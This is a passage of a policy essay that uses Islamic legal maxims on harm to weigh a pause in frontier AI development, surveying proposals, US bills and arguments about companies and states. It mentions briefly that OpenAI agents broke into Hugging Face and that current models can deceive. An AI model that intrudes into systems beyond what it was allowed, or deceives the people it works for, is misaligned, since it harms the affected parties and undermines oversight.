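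Al-Ghazali was strict about shooting at captives, but he accepted something like a wager when the precaution required little sacrifice. In *The Alchemy of Happiness* he imagines a hungry man who is about to eat when someone tells him that a snake has spat venom on the food. The man would rather stay hungry than eat it, although his informant may be lying. Al-Ghazali thinks that people who doubt the afterlife should reason the same way and give up their sins, since they would lose a few pleasures at most and might escape endless punishment.

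The hungry man has a little evidence, since another person has warned him of a particular danger, and he gives up only his own meal if he heeds the warning. The archers had to be nearly certain because they would be killing other people. The two cases suggest that al-Ghazali wanted more evidence for a precaution the more it harmed others. A pause falls somewhere between them. People would lose far more than a meal, and some patients may die as a result, but a pause does not require anyone to kill.

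If advocates of a pause count only people alive today, their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. A one-year pause would be justified if it reduced the risk by 1 in 1,370, and governments already take risks in that range seriously. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, or 1 in 8,500, and the law requires drivers to wear seat belts because of that risk. The reduction needed to justify the pause is about six times that entire yearly risk. But police can count road deaths, while the figure for AI depends on forecasters who disagree by a factor of more than twenty.

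## Whether a pause would avert the harm, and who could impose it

The break-even calculation assumed that a pause would lower the risk of extinction. If a pause would not do so, the maxim cannot support it, because a jurist can put averting a harm ahead of securing a benefit only when the proposed act would avert the harm. If only one company paused, another might create the same danger a few months later.

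### The rule against removing harm with equal harm

A separate rule, article 25 of the Majalla, holds that nobody may remove a harm by causing an equal one (*al-darar la yuzal bi-mithlihi*). Under this rule, Muhsin and colleagues accept a remedy that leaves no harm or a lesser one, which is why a surgeon may cut a patient to cure a serious illness. They reject a remedy that causes an equal or greater harm. In a famine, for example, a man may not give someone equally hungry the food he needs himself, because he would then starve in the other's place.

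This rule suits the dispute over a pause better than the maxim does, since it compares harms with harms. If stopping one developer leads to a catastrophe at a less careful one, the rule counts against the pause. If some patients die because of a pause, but it makes it sufficiently less likely that everyone dies, the rule allows it. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah, in *Sub-Maxims Related to the Minimization of Harms in Unavoidable Circumstances*, go further and make it a duty to accept the lesser harm when that prevents the greater.

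They also recount a story in which stopping a harm partway would have made it worse. A Bedouin began urinating in the Prophet's mosque, and the companions shouted at him. The Prophet told them to let him finish and then pour a bucket of water over the spot, because stopping him halfway would have hurt him and soiled more of the floor. An opponent of a pause could argue that stopping the most careful AI company halfway would also make things worse, by leaving the work to careless ones. But the harm in the mosque had already begun and could be washed away, whereas the AI catastrophe has not happened and nobody could repair the damage if it did.

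### What the main proposals would stop

People often describe quite different proposals as a pause. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition. Under its text, given in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, nobody could develop superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This is less than a pause, because companies could still build models stronger than today's if these fell short of the institute's threshold of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks.

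Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says it is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This understates the text, which calls for a prohibition, though a conditional one, much as the Fiqh Academy's permission is conditional. A jurist concerned only with the danger would need the condition about scientific consensus, while the condition about public support addresses the complaint that nobody has asked the people at risk. In the institute's own American poll, 64 percent wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement.

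The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 asks for much less. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Even a jurist who opposed a pause could support this request, since preparing the tools gives up hardly any benefit.

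Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a law that would slow development without a general halt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the plan Amodei published in November 2026. Under it, government or licensed testers could block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's suggestion of a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

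Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that powerful AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The company had sounded more open to a pause in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down. Amodei's plan is a form of conditional development, but it could still stop every leading company if they all failed the tests.

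### The bills before the US Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

| Bill | Status | Who tests the models | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow |
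| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's bill | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act could readily produce something close to a pause, because the regulator could allow very little growth in capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

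The bills' prospects are uncertain. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that the Democrats control. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that there was no consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. The White House has since introduced some regulation itself, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

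### Evidence that a pause would help

Supporters of a pause have to explain how the time would be used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when people first called for a pause, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves. Studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on making models act as people intend could greatly reduce the risk. His view of what more time could achieve is useful to supporters of a general pause because he opposes one himself, though it is still only an opinion.

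Anthropic's recent delay is a small piece of evidence that engineers would have useful work to do during a pause. The company postponed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this helped it move staff to security work, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. But the count does not show how many of the issues were serious, and making a computer more secure does not make the model running on it more trustworthy.

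The Straits Times also reports a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If safety research is not speeding up as much, it falls further behind the models every month, and a delay now may do more good than a delay later.

Legislators also need time. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, an 18-month pause would last until most of its measures were in force, while a 90-day wait would end more than a year too soon.

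One pause that scientists imposed on themselves went well. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. But the biologists were a fairly small community, and no company's share price depended on who finished first.

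### Evidence that a pause would do harm

The main fear is that a pause would help less careful developers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh adds Amodei's estimate that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. On these figures, an American company that paused alone for a year would lose its lead to other American companies, and the United States might lose its lead to China if it paused alone.

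In *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that a lead allows a company to be cautious, because it can spend more on monitoring, or delay when something looks dangerous. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is plausible, but it assumes that the leaders use their lead for safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the leading companies, and Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

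Computing power might also accumulate during a pause. If the amount available for training doubled every year, then after a two-year pause a company could train its next model with four times as much as before. Without the pause, it might have taken two smaller steps and learned something from the first. The sudden jump could offset some of the safety gained from the pause.

This objection depends on how governments design the pause. They could limit the size of the first training runs after it ends, and companies might build fewer data centers if they could not use them to train stronger models. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit the inputs to frontier development, which could include computing power, as well as capabilities. Nobody has tried this with AI, so the size of the jump is a guess.

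Others worry that a pause might never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely, since people would not forget about a technology as useful as AI. She also thinks that slowing AI too much would do very little harm compared with failing to stop it. She may be too confident that development would resume. The United States built very few nuclear power stations for decades after public opinion turned against them, even though people still knew they were useful.

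Nuclear test bans are a mixed precedent for a pause among rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that allowed tests only underground. The treaty did not stop the arms race, but it greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that people breathed and ate. An agreement can therefore remove part of the harm while rivals keep competing, as long as it covers the most damaging part of what they do.

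There is little evidence on either side. Nobody has halted frontier AI development everywhere, even for a month, so the arguments for and against a long pause rest largely on predictions about how companies and governments would behave.

### An engineer deciding whether to take part

An engineer at a frontier company controls little except her own work. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that an employee who thinks her company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign immediately and explain her concerns to the media and governments. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) agrees that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

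Her employer would probably replace her. If the new engineer did the same work equally well, her resignation would avert no harm, and the maxim would give her no reason to leave. She would have more effect by telling people what she knows, because they could still act on her warning after she was replaced.

However, jurists also consider whether a person helps cause a harm that would happen without him. Muhsin and colleagues report a dispute about a man whose enemies will kill him unless he jumps off a cliff. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, let him choose. Two of his leading pupils, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, said he should not jump, because that would be like suicide. The man dies either way, but the pupils thought it mattered whether he caused his own death. By their reasoning, an engineer who expects the catastrophe even if she leaves still has a reason not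 to help cause it.

That reason is strong only if she has good evidence that her work is dangerous, since building AI is lawful by default. It is weaker if her job is to find faults in safeguards, because her departure might increase the danger. If her job is to make models more capable, she could ask to move to other work before resigning. Parekh reports that Anthropic has been transferring more than a hundred technical staff to work on alignment and security, so the request might be granted.

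### One company stopping alone

A company has more influence than an engineer, because its absence would change the race. The writer Scott Alexander opposes SURA. As Buterin describes Alexander's fallback plan, the companies most concerned about safety would build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use their lead to make it safe before releasing it. Buterin objects that this is no different from a plain race for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies. The dispute is therefore about what a company should do if its rivals refuse to pause.

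Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 4 percent if a careful company continues. If it stops and its rivals carry on, the risk rises to 5 percent, because less careful people now lead. If it stops and they stop too, the risk falls to 2 percent. Let *q* be the chance that they follow. Leaving aside the delayed cures, stopping lowers the risk on average when

5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* < 4,

that is, when *q* is more than one third. These numbers are invented, but they show that the company does not need to be sure of its rivals. If a jurist counted harm double, the extra weight would again cancel out.

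Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a safer version, in which the company stops training, moves its staff to safety and product work, and resumes if others do not follow. It would then fall only slightly behind. If the risk after a failed attempt were 4.2 percent instead of 5, the company should try whenever *q* is more than about 9 percent. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was having any effect. A rival might announce a pause and continue in private.

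Häggström rejects such conditions. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He is scornful of Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He calculates that if the point of no return were six generations away, the waits would add 84 days in all. The Straits Times also notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. Häggström is right that the promise is small, but under his principle a company must stop only if stopping delays the catastrophe, and a company with rivals close behind cannot be sure that it would.

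A company that continues development may claim self-defense, saying it needs strong AI to protect people from someone else's AI. Al-Shatibi's classification of lawful acts gives this argument limited support. According to Muhsin and colleagues, he allows a person acting in self-defense to cause a private harm, but prohibits an act that harms the general public, even if the person intends no harm. An AI catastrophe would be a public harm, so good intentions would not be enough, and the company would have to show that going ahead makes the public safer.

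### States acting together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies look to governments. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but a developer that slows down alone may lose to the rest. Governments can solve this by binding all developers at once, so that no rival takes over the work. The maxim and the rule against equal harm would then both support a pause, if the danger is great enough to justify the losses.

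One government could impose a pause only on the companies under its control. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead in AI to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up. A pause in the United States alone might still help if it persuaded China to join, or if Chinese companies were far enough behind to leave time for research, but otherwise it would move the danger to another country.

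States acting together would need a way to detect cheating. In September 2026, lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) asked frontier companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing that third parties could verify. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with much the same access as employees. These evaluators could see whether a known company was training a new model, but they would not find a secret laboratory.

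Qur'an 8:58 tells the Prophet that if he fears treachery from people with whom he has a treaty, he should openly renounce it, so that both sides know it has ended. A jurist could model an agreement to pause frontier AI on this verse. Each state would keep to the pause as long as inspectors found no serious violation, and would announce its withdrawal before resuming development. This would not prevent cheating, but states might be more willing to join if they could leave.

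Muslim-majority governments could not impose such a pause themselves, since the leading developers are American and Chinese. They could sign an agreement and press others to sign. Some also have influence as investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI.

Jurists let a ruler restrict something lawful, but article 58 of the Majalla requires a ruler's treatment of the people to serve their welfare. Muhsin and colleagues say that officials with the proper authority may make rules to prevent harm, based on public interest (*maslaha mursala*) and policy that accords with Islamic law (*siyasa shar'iyya*). These officials may impose a private harm to prevent a public one, for example by forcing a hoarder to sell goods at a reasonable price. They owe compensation if the private loss is permanent, and al-Shatibi requires land or money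 for an owner whose land becomes the site of a mosque. A government that paused frontier AI would therefore need evidence that the public would benefit, and might owe companies compensation if the pause became permanent. It could not compensate patients who died waiting for a treatment, so it would have a strong reason to keep funding medical research that the pause allows.
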